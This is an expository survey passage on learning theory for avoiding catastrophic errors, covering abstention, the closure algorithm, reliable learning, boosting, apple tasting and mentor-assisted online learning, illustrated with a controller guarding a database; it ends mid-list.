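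Yu and Blanchard obtained the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner could estimate the shattering probabilities if it had even a modest set of inputs that it knew to be genuine. It has no such set, so their algorithm creates a separate predictor for every set of past rounds up to a certain size. At least one of these predictors uses only genuine inputs, and the algorithm combines their votes so that it does nearly as well as the good ones. The resulting bounds are about T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any α up to 1/3, so the best combined total is about T^(3/4).

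Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. Their new potential adds up β^k for every unresolved group of k past inputs. A group is unresolved if the answers to all the other inputs leave every labeling of the group possible. Extra copies of an input can't dilute this sum, but they can distort any average over past inputs. An adversary could insert the same input thousands of times and make the fraction of unresolved inputs look tiny, although the learner has found out nothing new.

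A new input can increase this potential by a factor of at most 1 + β, while a mistake still reduces it to at most three quarters of its value, so the number of mistakes is at most roughly proportional to βT. To bound the number of clean abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues imagine rearranging the genuine inputs. Only about 2d/β of the inputs in any history would make the learner abstain if they arrived last. Genuine inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so after i of them, the chance that the latest is one of these is at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over the run bounds the expected number of clean abstentions by a constant times (d/β) log T. Giving older inputs more weight removes the logarithm.

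For any 0 ≤ α < 1, this gives order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) expected clean abstentions. If α makes the two about equal, both are of order √(dT). With d = 3 and a million rounds, the mistake bound is then about 11,900, compared with 144 when the learner knows the distribution.

The argument about rearranging inputs requires an adversary that chooses its insertions in advance, because reordering the genuine inputs would otherwise change what it inserts. For adversaries that react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues have a similar result for classes with some additional structure. Whether a similar result holds for all classes with finite VC dimension is an open question. Linear rules have the required structure, but with p features their mistake bound includes an extra term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. Ignoring its unknown constant, this term is 16 million for two features and a million rounds,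 so the bound is useful only for much longer runs.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their trade-off for adversaries that plan in advance. For each VC dimension d, there is a class on which any learner with at most A expected clean abstentions makes at least dT/(1024A) expected mistakes against some adversary, provided that d ≤ A ≤ T/32. When d = 3, keeping expected mistakes below ten over a billion rounds requires more than 290,000 expected clean abstentions in the worst case. Over ten billion rounds, it requires more than 2.9 million. Keeping expected mistakes bounded therefore requires worst-case clean abstentions to grow in proportion to T, and halving the abstentions doubles the lower bound on expected mistakes.

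## When only one kind of error is catastrophic

A budget of k mistakes, like a mistake bound, gives both kinds of error equal weight. But for a controller that guards a database, often the only error that can be catastrophic is a false acceptance, which means running a dangerous operation. We can count these separately from false rejections, where the controller declines a safe operation. A learner can then often guarantee zero false acceptances with far fewer false rejections than the number of abstentions a KWIK learner needs to avoid every error.

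A KWIK learner must be certain before it runs or declines an operation, so it has to ask whenever it is unsure. A learner that is allowed to reject wrongly needs certainty only before it runs an operation. It declines the rest without asking, and errs only when a declined operation was safe.

Suppose exactly one of a million possible requests is safe, as when a single password opens an account. As in the one-hazard problem, a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999,999 times. A learner that declines every request it doesn't know to be safe makes at most one error, when it declines the right password the first time.

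### The closure algorithm

The cautious strategy is to accept an example only if every rule in the class that fits the evidence accepts it. If the true rule is in the class, it is always one of those rules, so the learner never makes a false acceptance. It is harder to tell whether the learner will accept enough examples to be useful.

*Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) analyzes the standard version, the closure algorithm. This algorithm keeps the smallest region in the class that contains every operation known to be safe, and accepts only operations inside that region.

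Suppose each operation has n yes-or-no features, and it is safe exactly when it meets every condition on an unknown list, such as "has an invoice number" and "does not go to an external recipient". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The controller declines everything until it learns that some operation was safe.
2. It writes down all n features of that operation as its list of conditions.
3. From then on, it runs an operation only if it meets every condition on the list.
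4. If it declines an operation that turns out to be safe, it deletes the conditions that the operation failed.

A safe operation meets all the true conditions, so the list made in step 2 includes all of them, and step 4 never deletes one. Anything the controller runs therefore meets every true condition and is safe. The first safe operation causes one false rejection, and each later false rejection deletes at least one of the n conditions, so there can be at most n + 1 false rejections. With 20 features, there are about a million possible inputs and at most 21 false rejections, whereas a KWIK learner might abstain more than a million times.

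Here is an example with four features, in which an operation is safe if it has an invoice and an approval:

| Safe operation that the controller declines | Conditions on the list afterwards |
|---|---|
| Internal recipient, invoice, approval, office hours | All four |
| External recipient, invoice, approval, office hours | Invoice, approval, office hours |
| Internal recipient, invoice, approval, at night | Invoice, approval |

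The list is now correct, so the controller will make no more errors. Each true condition stays on the list and lowers the maximum number of false rejections by one, so the controller could have made five only if every operation had been safe.

Copies of the controller can also pool what they have learned. In *Distributed Learning, Communication Complexity and Privacy* (2012), learners with separate data each send their smallest consistent rule to a center, which combines them. When the rules are lists of conditions, the center keeps only the conditions that appear on every list. A thousand copies that do this regularly need not all repeat the same false rejections.

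### Which classes it works for

Lists of conditions suit the closure algorithm because the overlap of two safe regions is a region of the same type. An operation meets two lists exactly when it meets the combined list. A class with this property is called intersection-closed. The region the controller accepts is then itself one of the candidate rules, and learning that an operation was dangerous never changes it. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives other examples of intersection-closed classes, including boxes, where each feature must lie within some range.

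A worst-case bound also requires a limit on how often the accepted region can grow. Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues prove in *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) that for an intersection-closed class, the number of mistakes the algorithm makes is at most the number of steps in the longest chain of ever larger regions. With n features, the chain of condition lists has n + 1 steps. With eight possible payment limits, the chain has seven steps, so if the true limit is $8,000, an adversary can make the controller decline safe payments of $1,500, $2,500 and so on up to $7,500. Halving makes fewer mistakes, but they can all be false acceptances. If the limit can be any real number, the chain is endless, and an adversary can keep forcing false rejections forever.

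Random order keeps false rejections rare even when a class contains endless chains. Suppose an operation is safe if its amount and its time of day both lie within unknown ranges, which form a rectangle. The controller wrongly declines the latest operation only if it is safe and lies outside the smallest rectangle around all the earlier safe ones. That operation must then be the furthest out of the safe ones on at least one of the four sides. At most four of the first t operations can be in that position, and in random order each operation is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a false rejection in round t is at most 4/t. The expected number of false rejections over a billion rounds is therefore at most about 85. Helmbold and colleagues prove the same bound for every intersection-closed class, with the VC dimension in place of 4. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the operations,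 provided that they arrive in random order.

Less structured safe regions lead to more false rejections. Dmitriev and colleagues also consider safe regions of any convex shape, with random inputs that are not too concentrated. Over T rounds, the expected number of false rejections can grow like T^(1/3) with two features and T^(9/11) with ten. Ignoring constants, a billion rounds would give about a thousand false rejections with two features and 23 million with ten.

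The strategy fails if we swap the labels in the earlier example, so that an operation is dangerous exactly when it meets every condition on an unknown list. If the list mentions all 20 features, this is the one-hazard problem again, and the controller may decline more than a million safe operations in a row. It still never accepts a dangerous operation, but it learns little more than a memorized list of safe ones.

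The swapped class is not closed under intersection. "Everything except A" and "everything except B" are both possible safe regions, but their overlap, "everything except A and B", may not be one. Adding the missing overlaps fixes this, but the class then contains every possible region, so knowing that one operation is safe gives no information about any other.

Dmitriev and colleagues give another example, in which the safe region consists of two separate intervals. As with the unknown band of dangerous payments, the gap could lie between any two safe amounts, so the closure algorithm accepts only the exact amounts already known to be safe.

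For zero false acceptances at a low cost, it is therefore safety, rather than danger, that needs a short list of conditions.

### What the controller must find out

The closure algorithm learns only from its false rejections. The operations it runs provide no new information, because they were already known to be safe. Without feedback on whether declined operations were safe, as in apple tasting, it stays at step 1 and declines everything. It still makes no false acceptances, but the limit of n + 1 false rejections no longer holds.

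Someone has to review declined operations to find false rejections, and the bound on false rejections doesn't limit the number of reviews. The reviewer can't tell in advance which operations the controller was wrong to decline, so the dangerous ones need checking too. Reviewing a random sample reduces the work but adds false rejections. With 20 features and a review of 1% of declined operations, at most 21 reviews can reveal a false rejection, and the controller makes an average of 100 false rejections for each one revealed. The expected total is therefore at most 2,100 false rejections, still with no false acceptances.

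The review must not repeat the controller's own decision, as happens when a log marks every declined operation as dangerous. Dmitriev and colleagues study this problem with an adversary that sometimes gives the learner one of its own past answers in place of the truth. These replayed answers can make halving delete the true rule. They never mislead the closure algorithm, because its past answers of "safe" were all correct and it ignores answers of "dangerous". But the algorithm learns nothing from these rounds, and the bound counts mistakes only in rounds where the learner received the true answer.

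An error in the other direction is much more serious. If a reviewer marks a single dangerous operation as safe, the controller may permanently delete a condition it needs.

The controller can also allow an unsafe operation when every answer it receives is correct, if the true rule isn't in the class of rules it can learn. Suppose an operation is safe if the data are encrypted or the recipient is internal. After a safe encrypted transfer to an outsider and a safe unencrypted transfer to a colleague, the controller treats both features as irrelevant and sends unencrypted data to an outsider.

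Helmbold and colleagues extend the method to rules with exceptions, such as "safe if it meets these conditions, unless it also meets those". One closure algorithm learns the main conditions and another learns the exceptions. With 20 features, the two algorithms make at most 42 mistakes in total, but up to 21 of these can be false acceptances, because the controller discovers the exceptions by running them.

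### Reliable learning from random examples

In statistical versions of the problem, the learner trains on random labeled examples before anyone uses it. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) consider a learner that outputs a program which answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program is right whenever it answers yes or no. A program that always answers "I don't know" would meet this requirement, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

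Bad luck in training can make such a program less useful but never unreliable. A controller that runs only the operations the program labels "yes" therefore makes no false acceptances, no matter how long it operates, even if the inputs change after training.

Rivest and Sloan achieve this by having a teacher break a complicated rule into simple parts and teach one part at a time. The learner handles each part much as the enumeration algorithm would. In their example, the learner studies a simplified tax definition of a dependent in seven steps. It can answer "I don't know" instead of guessing when asked about a great-great-great-granddaughter. The method assumes realizability and requires a teacher who knows the right parts and labels examples of each.

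Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption that some rule is right about everything. Their main example is a spam filter, where deleting a genuine email is much worse than letting spam through. In our terms, a positive reliable learner must meet two requirements with probability at least 1 − δ:

- False acceptances make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
- Its false rejection rate is at most ε above the lowest rate of any rule in the class that makes no false acceptances.

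"Reliable" has a weaker meaning here because it limits the rate of errors, not their number. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) uses the same standard for "fully reliable" learning, in which the learner may also abstain but may still be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs.

Kalai and colleagues show how to turn an ordinary learner into a positive reliable one by altering its training data. They keep each "safe" label with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and otherwise change it to "dangerous". On the altered data, accepting a safe operation instead of rejecting it lowers the error by ε/2 on average, while accepting a dangerous one raises it by 1. With ε = 1%, one false acceptance cancels the benefit of 200 correct ones.

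The disadvantage is that the ordinary learner must come within ε²/2 of the best possible error, which is one in 20,000 for ε = 1%. Keeping the expected number of false acceptances to 0.01 over a billion operations would require ε = 10⁻¹¹, so the learner would have to come within 5 × 10⁻²³ of the best possible error. No realistic amount of data would get this method that close.

In return, tolerating a small rate of catastrophic errors makes some hard classes easy to learn. Kanade and Thaler give a fast positive reliable algorithm for rules that label an operation safe if it has at least one of an unknown set of features. This is the swapped problem from before, since an operation is dangerous exactly when it has none of those features. On this problem, a learner that may never accept a dangerous operation might have to decline a million safe ones. If it only has to keep the rate of such errors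 low, it can ignore a single rare combination of features, even one that wipes the database.

### Which pairs of error rates boosting can improve

Boosting combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. In the classical theory, a weak predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, and both kinds of error count equally. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) determines when boosting works if the two error rates have separate limits.

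Suppose a learning method always finds a predictor with a false acceptance rate of at most a and a false rejection rate of at most b, whatever distribution the inputs come from. Both rates are fractions of all inputs. The same researchers showed in 2025 that boosting can make the total error as small as desired if √a + √b is less than 1. Otherwise, this guarantee is not enough for boosting, because coin tosses that ignore the input can meet the same limits.

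For example, a method with limits of 0.1% for false acceptances and 90% for false rejections might be wrong about nine inputs in ten, but boosting can still make it accurate because the square roots of the limits add up to about 0.98, which is below 1. If the second limit is 94%, the sum is just above 1 and the guarantee is useless. Limits of 25% for both errors are also useless, because random guessing can meet them. If a fraction s of inputs is safe, accepting each input at random with probability s makes both error rates s(1 − s), which is never more than 25%.

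The 2026 paper covers methods whose error limits depend on the distribution. Suppose a method guarantees no false acceptances and at most 50% false rejections on some distributions, and no false rejections and at most 50% false acceptances on others. Boosting could improve either guarantee if it always held, but it can't improve a method that may switch between them. Such a method could reject everything when at most half the inputs are safe and accept everything otherwise, without looking at any individual input.

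We can test any set of possible limits by plotting each pair as a point (a, b) and adding every weighted average of those points. Bressan and colleagues prove that boosting works exactly when every resulting point satisfies √a + √b < 1. In the example, the midpoint is 25% for both errors, so the sum is exactly 1 and boosting doesn't work. If boosting can improve the error rates at all, it can make them arbitrarily small.

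They also give an algorithm that doesn't need the limits in advance. It guesses a weight for false acceptances relative to false rejections and tries to boost with it. If this fails, the failure shows whether the weight was too high or too low, so the algorithm halves the range and tries again.

The final predictor has a total error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This again limits the rate of false acceptances but not their count.

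## Apple tasting, where only the risky action gives feedback

The closure algorithm never runs a dangerous operation, but someone has to tell it when it has declined a safe one. Often nobody can, because the only way to find out what an operation would have done is to run it. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, study a learner in this position. Like someone who has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is rotten, the learner gets feedback only on what it accepts:

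1. An input arrives.
2. The learner accepts or rejects it.
3. If it accepts, it finds out whether the input was safe. If it rejects, it finds out nothing.

False acceptances and false rejections both count as mistakes, but the learner sees only its false acceptances. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Users can report spam that reaches the inbox, but they usually don't see a genuine email that went to the spam folder. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a more serious case, where a prisoner stays in prison because of a prediction that they would commit another crime, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

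### Turning a standard learner into an apple taster

Long and colleagues relate this model to the standard one, in which the learner sees every answer, by counting the standard learner's two kinds of error separately. Suppose a standard learner makes at most A false acceptances and R false rejections. An apple-tasting learner can use it as follows:

1. If the standard learner would accept the input, accept it.
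2. If the standard learner would reject the input, accept it anyway with a small probability p.
3. After each acceptance, give the standard learner the answer. After a rejection, leave it unchanged.

Raman and colleagues give a short proof that this works. The standard learner still makes at most A false acceptances, and the random acceptances in step 2 add at most pT more on average over T rounds. False rejections are harder to limit because rejecting gives no feedback, so the standard learner can repeat the same error many times. But each time it would wrongly reject, step 2 accepts instead with probability p, which reveals the error. This can happen at most R times, so the expected number of false rejections is at most R/p. Choosing p = √(R/T) makes pT and R/p equal, and the expected total number of mistakes is at most A + 2√(RT).

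For lists of conditions on 20 features, the closure algorithm with full feedback makes no false acceptances (A = 0) and at most 21 false rejections (R = 21). With apple tasting feedback over a million rounds, p is about 0.46% and the bound rises to 9,165 mistakes, about half of which can be false acceptances.

The same calculation applies to reviewing a random sample of declined operations, as in the previous section, but a reviewer can check an operation without running it. Here, every check runs an operation that may be dangerous. A more cautious controller can lower p, but the bound on false rejections then rises in proportion. With p = 0.01%, the controller runs on average at most 100 operations at random in a million rounds, and the bound is 210,000.

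The designer can also start from a different standard learner. The conference version, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992), gives a strategy for trading false acceptances against false rejections when the learner sees every answer. Because the bound multiplies R by T but not A, the smallest total usually comes from a standard learner that rarely rejects wrongly. If false acceptances are catastrophic, a controller instead needs a learner that rarely accepts wrongly.

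### Why √T mistakes can be unavoidable

Suppose a controller receives 1,000 kinds of request, and each kind arrives 1,000 times in a row, for a million rounds. At most one kind is safe, and requests of the other kinds give no information about which one it is. With full feedback, a controller that declines everything until it learns that a request was safe makes at most one mistake.

With apple tasting, it can try each kind once, at a cost of up to 1,000 false acceptances. Or it can decline everything, in which case it wrongly declines 1,000 requests if one kind is safe. Trying only some of the kinds doesn't help either. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, analyze an adversary that makes every kind dangerous with a probability of about one third, and otherwise picks one kind at random to be safe. The controller decides how many kinds it is willing to try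 before giving up, and stops early if it finds the safe one:

| Kinds it is willing to try | Expected false acceptances | Expected false rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 666 | 666 |
| 500 | 417 | 333 | 750 |
| All 1,000 | 666 | 0 | 666 |

No strategy has an expected total below 666. With d kinds that each arrive d times, there are T = d² rounds and the minimum expected total is about 2d/3, or two thirds of √T. The first and last rows have the same total, but only the first row's controller never runs a dangerous request.

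A deterministic controller can keep its mistakes to order √T in this example. Chase and Mehalel describe a rule, similar to one from the original work on apple tasting, that tries a kind of request only after declining it √T times. The controller therefore wrongly declines the safe kind at most √T times. Each false acceptance also requires √T earlier declined requests of the same kind, so there can be at most √T false acceptances in T rounds. Over a million rounds, the controller makes at most 2,000 mistakes.

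### Effective width and the three growth rates

Raman and colleagues determine which classes of rules require √T mistakes. They use a version of Littlestone's mistake tree in which a path ends once w of the answers along it are "safe". The effective width of a class is the smallest w for which these trees have a limited depth. The expected number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case then grows in one of three ways:

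- If the effective width is 1, it stays below a constant.
- If the effective width is finite but at least 2, it grows like √T.
- If the effective width is infinite, it grows in proportion to T.

With full feedback, only the first and last of these rates are possible. The effective width is infinite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Both are infinite for payment limits that can be any real number.

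The tree treats the two answers differently because they can lead to very different numbers of mistakes. If the effective width is at least 2, the class has trees of any depth whose paths end at the first "safe" answer. The adversary uses such a tree and presents the input at each branching point √T times in a row. If the learner is at least 50% likely to accept at least one of the copies, the adversary makes that input dangerous and moves on to the next. Otherwise it makes the input safe, and the learner is at least 50% likely to reject all √T copies. The adversary either reaches a safe input or gets through √T dangerous ones, and in both cases the learner makes at least about √T/2 mistakes on average.

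Swapping the labels can change how fast mistakes accumulate. If exactly one of infinitely many requests is dangerous, the effective width is 1, and a controller that accepts every request until it meets the dangerous one makes one mistake. If exactly one is safe, the effective width is 2, and the number of mistakes over T rounds grows like √T. The Littlestone dimension is 1 in both cases.

When the effective width is 1, Raman and colleagues achieve a constant bound by accepting an input whenever any remaining rule labels it safe. This is the reverse of the closure algorithm. The learner never rejects a safe input, so all of its mistakes are false acceptances. With the eight payment limits, it can run seven dangerous payments.

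Every finite class has an effective width of 1, but the constant in its mistake bound can be very large. If one of a million passwords is correct, this learner may try 999,999 wrong ones. Accepting occasionally at random would keep the expected number of mistakes below about 63,000 over a billion rounds.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

A bound on the average number of mistakes allows some runs to be much worse, which matters if the mistakes are catastrophic. Chase and Mehalel give a deterministic learner for every class with a finite Littlestone dimension L. It makes at most on the order of √(L × T × log T) mistakes in every run, even if the adversary knows exactly how it works. Randomized learners can achieve an average of order √(L × T), but for some classes no deterministic learner can avoid the extra factor of √(log T).

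Their method generalizes the waiting rule to a list of N rules. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. When the learner rejects an input, it multiplies the weight of each rule that called the input safe by 2^η, where η is a small number that the designer chooses. The learner accepts an input once the remaining rules that call it safe have a combined weight of at least N. It accepts sooner when many rules call the input safe, because a false acceptance would eliminate all of them, and waits longer when only a few do.

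The true rule's weight goes up with every false rejection, so there can be at most about (log₂ N)/η false rejections. There can be at most order ηT false acceptances. Lowering η therefore makes the learner more cautious, but it raises the bound on false rejections by the same factor that it lowers the bound on false acceptances.

If the best rule is wrong about k inputs, the difference between bounds that hold with certainty and bounds on the average can be much larger. For classes with an effective width of 1, both are of order k. For classes with a larger finite width, a randomized learner makes about k + √T mistakes on average, while a deterministic one may make about √(kT) + √T, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the class. When k = 1,000 and T is a million, these come to about 2,000 and 33,000.

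### Overconfidence and underconfidence

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) generalizes the problem to learners that predict a set of possible outcomes. One of the examples is a car whose driver is unpredictable. The laws of physics don't determine where the car will go next, but they do rule out some positions, and the learner has to discover which. A prediction can be wrong in two ways:

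- An overconfidence mistake leaves out the outcome that actually happens.
- An underconfidence mistake includes an outcome that the true rule excludes.

Suppose a controller predicts whether an operation might lose data. If it predicts that the operation can't lose data and data is then lost, the loss immediately reveals an overconfidence mistake. If it predicts possible data loss for an operation that can never cause it, it makes an underconfidence mistake. This mistake may never be revealed, because even an operation that can lose data may lose none on a given run.

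When apple tasting is translated into this setting, a rule that labels an input safe permits only the outcome "safe", and a rule that labels it dangerous permits both "safe" and "dangerous". The learner accepts an input by predicting only "safe" and rejects it by predicting both outcomes. A false acceptance becomes an overconfidence mistake, and a false rejection becomes an underconfidence mistake. After a rejection, the translation records the outcome as "safe", which every rule permits. The record therefore eliminates no rules, just as a rejection in apple tasting gives no feedback.

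Kosoy proves that this translation preserves the best deterministic mistake bound. The general problem has the same three growth rates, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of possible outcomes is finite. As in apple tasting, having few rules helps less than it does with full feedback. Kosoy gives a class of n rules that can cause n − 1 mistakes within n² rounds, whereas halving makes at most log₂ n mistakes on n ordinary rules with full feedback.

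### When the learner picks the order

Devale and colleagues introduced self-directed apple tasting in November 2026. In this setting, the learner sees all n inputs beforehand and chooses the order in which to judge them. They compare this to a company that reads applications and then decides whom to interview, using the early interviews to learn which kinds of applicant are promising.

Letting the controller choose the order makes payment limits much easier to learn. It accepts payments from smallest to largest until one turns out to be dangerous, then declines the rest. It makes at most one mistake, even if the limit can be any real number, whereas it could be wrong in every round if an adversary chose the order. That one mistake is still a false acceptance, but of the smallest dangerous payment in the pile.

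Choosing the order doesn't help when the inputs reveal nothing about each other. In the example with 1,000 kinds of request, even a controller that can pick any order makes at least 666 mistakes in expectation. Devale and colleagues measure this problem with a version of the star number. This version is the size of the largest set of inputs for which one rule rejects the whole set and, for each input, another rule accepts only that one. It is 1 for payment limits and infinite if any one of infinitely many requests could be the only safe one.

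They prove that four growth rates are possible:

- If this star number is finite and a self-directed learner with full feedback would make a bounded number of mistakes, the number of mistakes stays bounded in apple tasting too.
- If the star number is finite but the number of mistakes with full feedback is unbounded, it grows without limit, but no faster than log n.
- If the star number is infinite and the VC dimension is finite, it grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors.
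- If the VC dimension is infinite, it grows in proportion to n.

Devale and colleagues had expected that no rate would fall between a constant and √n, and they spent a long time trying to prove a constant bound for every class with a finite star number. The AI model GPT 5.6 Pro then pointed them to a 1999 construction that became the basis of a counterexample.

At each step, the algorithm for the √n case sets aside every rule that labels only a few of the remaining inputs safe, since rejecting everything would cause few mistakes if such a rule were true. It then accepts the input that the largest number of remaining rules label safe. If this input is dangerous, all of those rules are wrong, so the learner eliminates many at once. When no rules are left, it rejects all remaining inputs.

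### Why a learner that takes no risks never learns

All of these bounds add the two kinds of error together. If a false acceptance could be catastrophic, the controller may have to avoid false acceptances completely. A controller that does so learns nothing from the inputs it accepts, like the closure algorithm, and in apple tasting it learns nothing from its rejections either. The set of inputs it accepts therefore never changes, and it always rejects safe inputs on which the rules disagree.

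Allowing a small probability of catastrophe hardly changes this. Suppose the same request arrives in all T rounds, and the controller can learn whether it is safe only by running it. If the request is dangerous, the controller must have at most a 1% chance of ever running it. So if the request is safe, the controller still has at least a 99% chance of declining it all T times.

Allowing some false acceptances lets the controller learn, but it can still make many false rejections. Suppose the controller may make at most m false acceptances on average, and an adversary sends it 2m kinds of request, T/(2m) times each. Again, at most one kind is safe. If all of them are dangerous, the controller can try at most m kinds on average. So if one kind picked at random is safe instead, there is at least a 50% chance that the controller never tries it and rejects all T/(2m) of those requests. The expected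 number of false rejections is therefore at least T/(4m), which is 25 million for ten allowed false acceptances over a billion rounds.

The number of false acceptances times the number of false rejections must therefore be at least T/4 in the worst case. If false acceptances stay bounded as T grows, false rejections must grow in proportion to T. Gangrade and colleagues found a similar trade-off between mistakes and excess abstentions for a learner that sees answers only when it abstains.

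Making the inputs random doesn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues give a simpler transformation for random inputs, but the same request can keep arriving even without an adversary. Choosing the order of the inputs doesn't help a learner that accepts only what is certain to be safe, because it learns nothing in any order. Knowing one safe input isn't enough either. A controller that knows a $4,000 payment is safe can run every smaller payment, but it can't find out whether a $4,001 payment is safe without taking a risk.

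The controller needs information it can get without running an operation that might be dangerous. A reviewer or mentor, for example, can judge the operations it declines. If they judge every declined operation correctly, the closure algorithm's limit on false rejections holds again.

Safe operations can also provide such information if their results show more than that they were safe. Suppose a payment is dangerous if it exceeds a fixed daily limit, and the receipt for a $4,000 payment shows that $900 of the limit was left. The controller then knows, without trying it, that a single payment of $4,900 would also be safe. Bandit models with an abstain action rely on a looser version of this, in which the result for one input indicates roughly what to expect from similar ones.

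## Maximizing the probability that no catastrophe ever happens

A mentor can give the controller the information it lacks in apple tasting, by showing it the right action before anyone has run a dangerous operation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, models a learner with such a mentor. The learner, called the agent, has the sole goal of maximizing the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe.

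### The product of payoffs

In each round, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor and takes the action the mentor shows it. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs over all T rounds is the probability that the agent never causes a catastrophe. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.98 over three rounds give it a 97% chance of never causing a catastrophe.

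As with the finite-sum condition, the rounds need not be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on the past. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through two rounds without a catastrophe is the chance of getting through the first times the chance of getting through the second given that the first went well, and likewise for any number of rounds. The earlier controller has a one-in-a-million chance of having a flaw that makes it wipe a database in every round, so its first payoff is 0.999999. If it gets through that round, it doesn't have the flaw, so every later payoff is 1 and the product stays at 99.9999%. Multiplying the unconditional chances of getting through each round would wrongly give about e^−1000 over a billion rounds.

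The agent never observes its payoffs. Plaut and colleagues point out that in practice we see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. An operation with a 1% risk usually looks the same afterwards as one with no risk. We may notice some close calls, but the model does not use them. In a follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues mention this as a limitation, because a person who has had serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, but their agent cannot learn this way.

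The agent therefore learns only from its queries, and a query doesn't reveal how dangerous the other actions are. It relies on local generalization to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Suppose the agent faces input x and takes the action the mentor would take on another input, x′. Its payoff then differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed constant. With L = 1 and inputs 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for x′ adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

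### Regret against the mentor

Regret here compares the agent with the mentor, whose policy is fixed but need not be optimal. The obvious measure is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02.

Plaut and colleagues use the difference between the logarithms of the two products instead. In this example it is also about 0.02, but the two measures can differ greatly if the mentor is unlikely to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of avoiding it and the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance. The difference of products is less than one in a million, even though the agent's chance is a thousand times smaller. The difference of logarithms is 6.9. The logarithmic measure is stricter, because whenever it goes to zero, the difference of products does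 too.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's payoffs stay above a positive minimum. If the agent takes an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe, its regret is infinite.

### Subconstant regret

The agent's expected total regret must be subconstant, meaning that it goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Sublinear regret is far too weak. Some earlier work on online learning also maximizes a product of payoffs, but its regret, measured on the logarithm of the product, is only sublinear. If that regret is √T, it reaches 1,000 after a million rounds, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^−1000 times that of the reference policy.

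Subconstant regret means that total regret shrinks as the horizon grows, comparing separate runs with different horizons. Within a single run, the total can never fall if the mentor is perfectly safe, but an agent that knows it will face a longer run can be more careful from the first round. Suppose it keeps its risk in each round to 1/T^1.5, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the risk per round is one in a million and the total is about 1%. Over a million rounds, the risk per round is one in a billion and the total is about 0.1%.

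For an agent that doesn't know T, Plaut and colleagues refer to the standard "doubling trick", in which the agent plans for a short run, then for one twice as long, and so on. This weakens the guarantee, because the total risk doesn't go to zero as the agent continues. In the example, if the first plan covers 10,000 rounds, the risks add up to at most about 3.4% over an endless run, and the only way to lower that total is to start with a longer plan.

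A geometric mean can also hide a high risk of catastrophe. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, compare learners by the geometric mean of their payoffs, which is the T-th root of the product. As Plaut and colleagues explain, a regret bound of this kind makes the average chance of catastrophe go to zero, but not the total chance. For example, let the risk in each round be 1/√T:

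| Rounds | Risk in each round | Geometric mean of payoffs | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.9 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.99 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | about 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

The geometric mean approaches 1, the score of a perfect agent, while the chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero.

### When the mentor is unsafe

Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in every round, its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 million rounds is about e^−100, and an agent with zero regret does no better. The agent can also spread the mentor's errors, because it may apply one unsafe answer to every similar input, and it can't notice the mistake because it sees no payoffs.

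Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 million rounds, the mentor's average risk must be at most about one in 10 billion per round. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 billion decisions without a catastrophe to support that figure. The requirement is less extreme if most inputs are harmless whatever anyone does. If only 1,000 of the inputs are dangerous, a risk of one in 100,000 on each of those is low enough.

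### Why rare queries are not enough

Plaut and colleagues also require the expected number of queries to be sublinear in T, which rules out an agent that queries in every round. They prove that without further assumptions, no agent can meet both requirements. With sublinear queries, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, even if the mentor never causes one. The worst-case regret then tends to 1, its maximum, if regret is defined as a difference of products, and grows without limit if it is defined as a difference of logarithms.

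The proof doesn't need an adversary that reacts to the agent. The inputs are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the payoffs never change during the run. There are two actions, and the problem is set up as follows:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal length.
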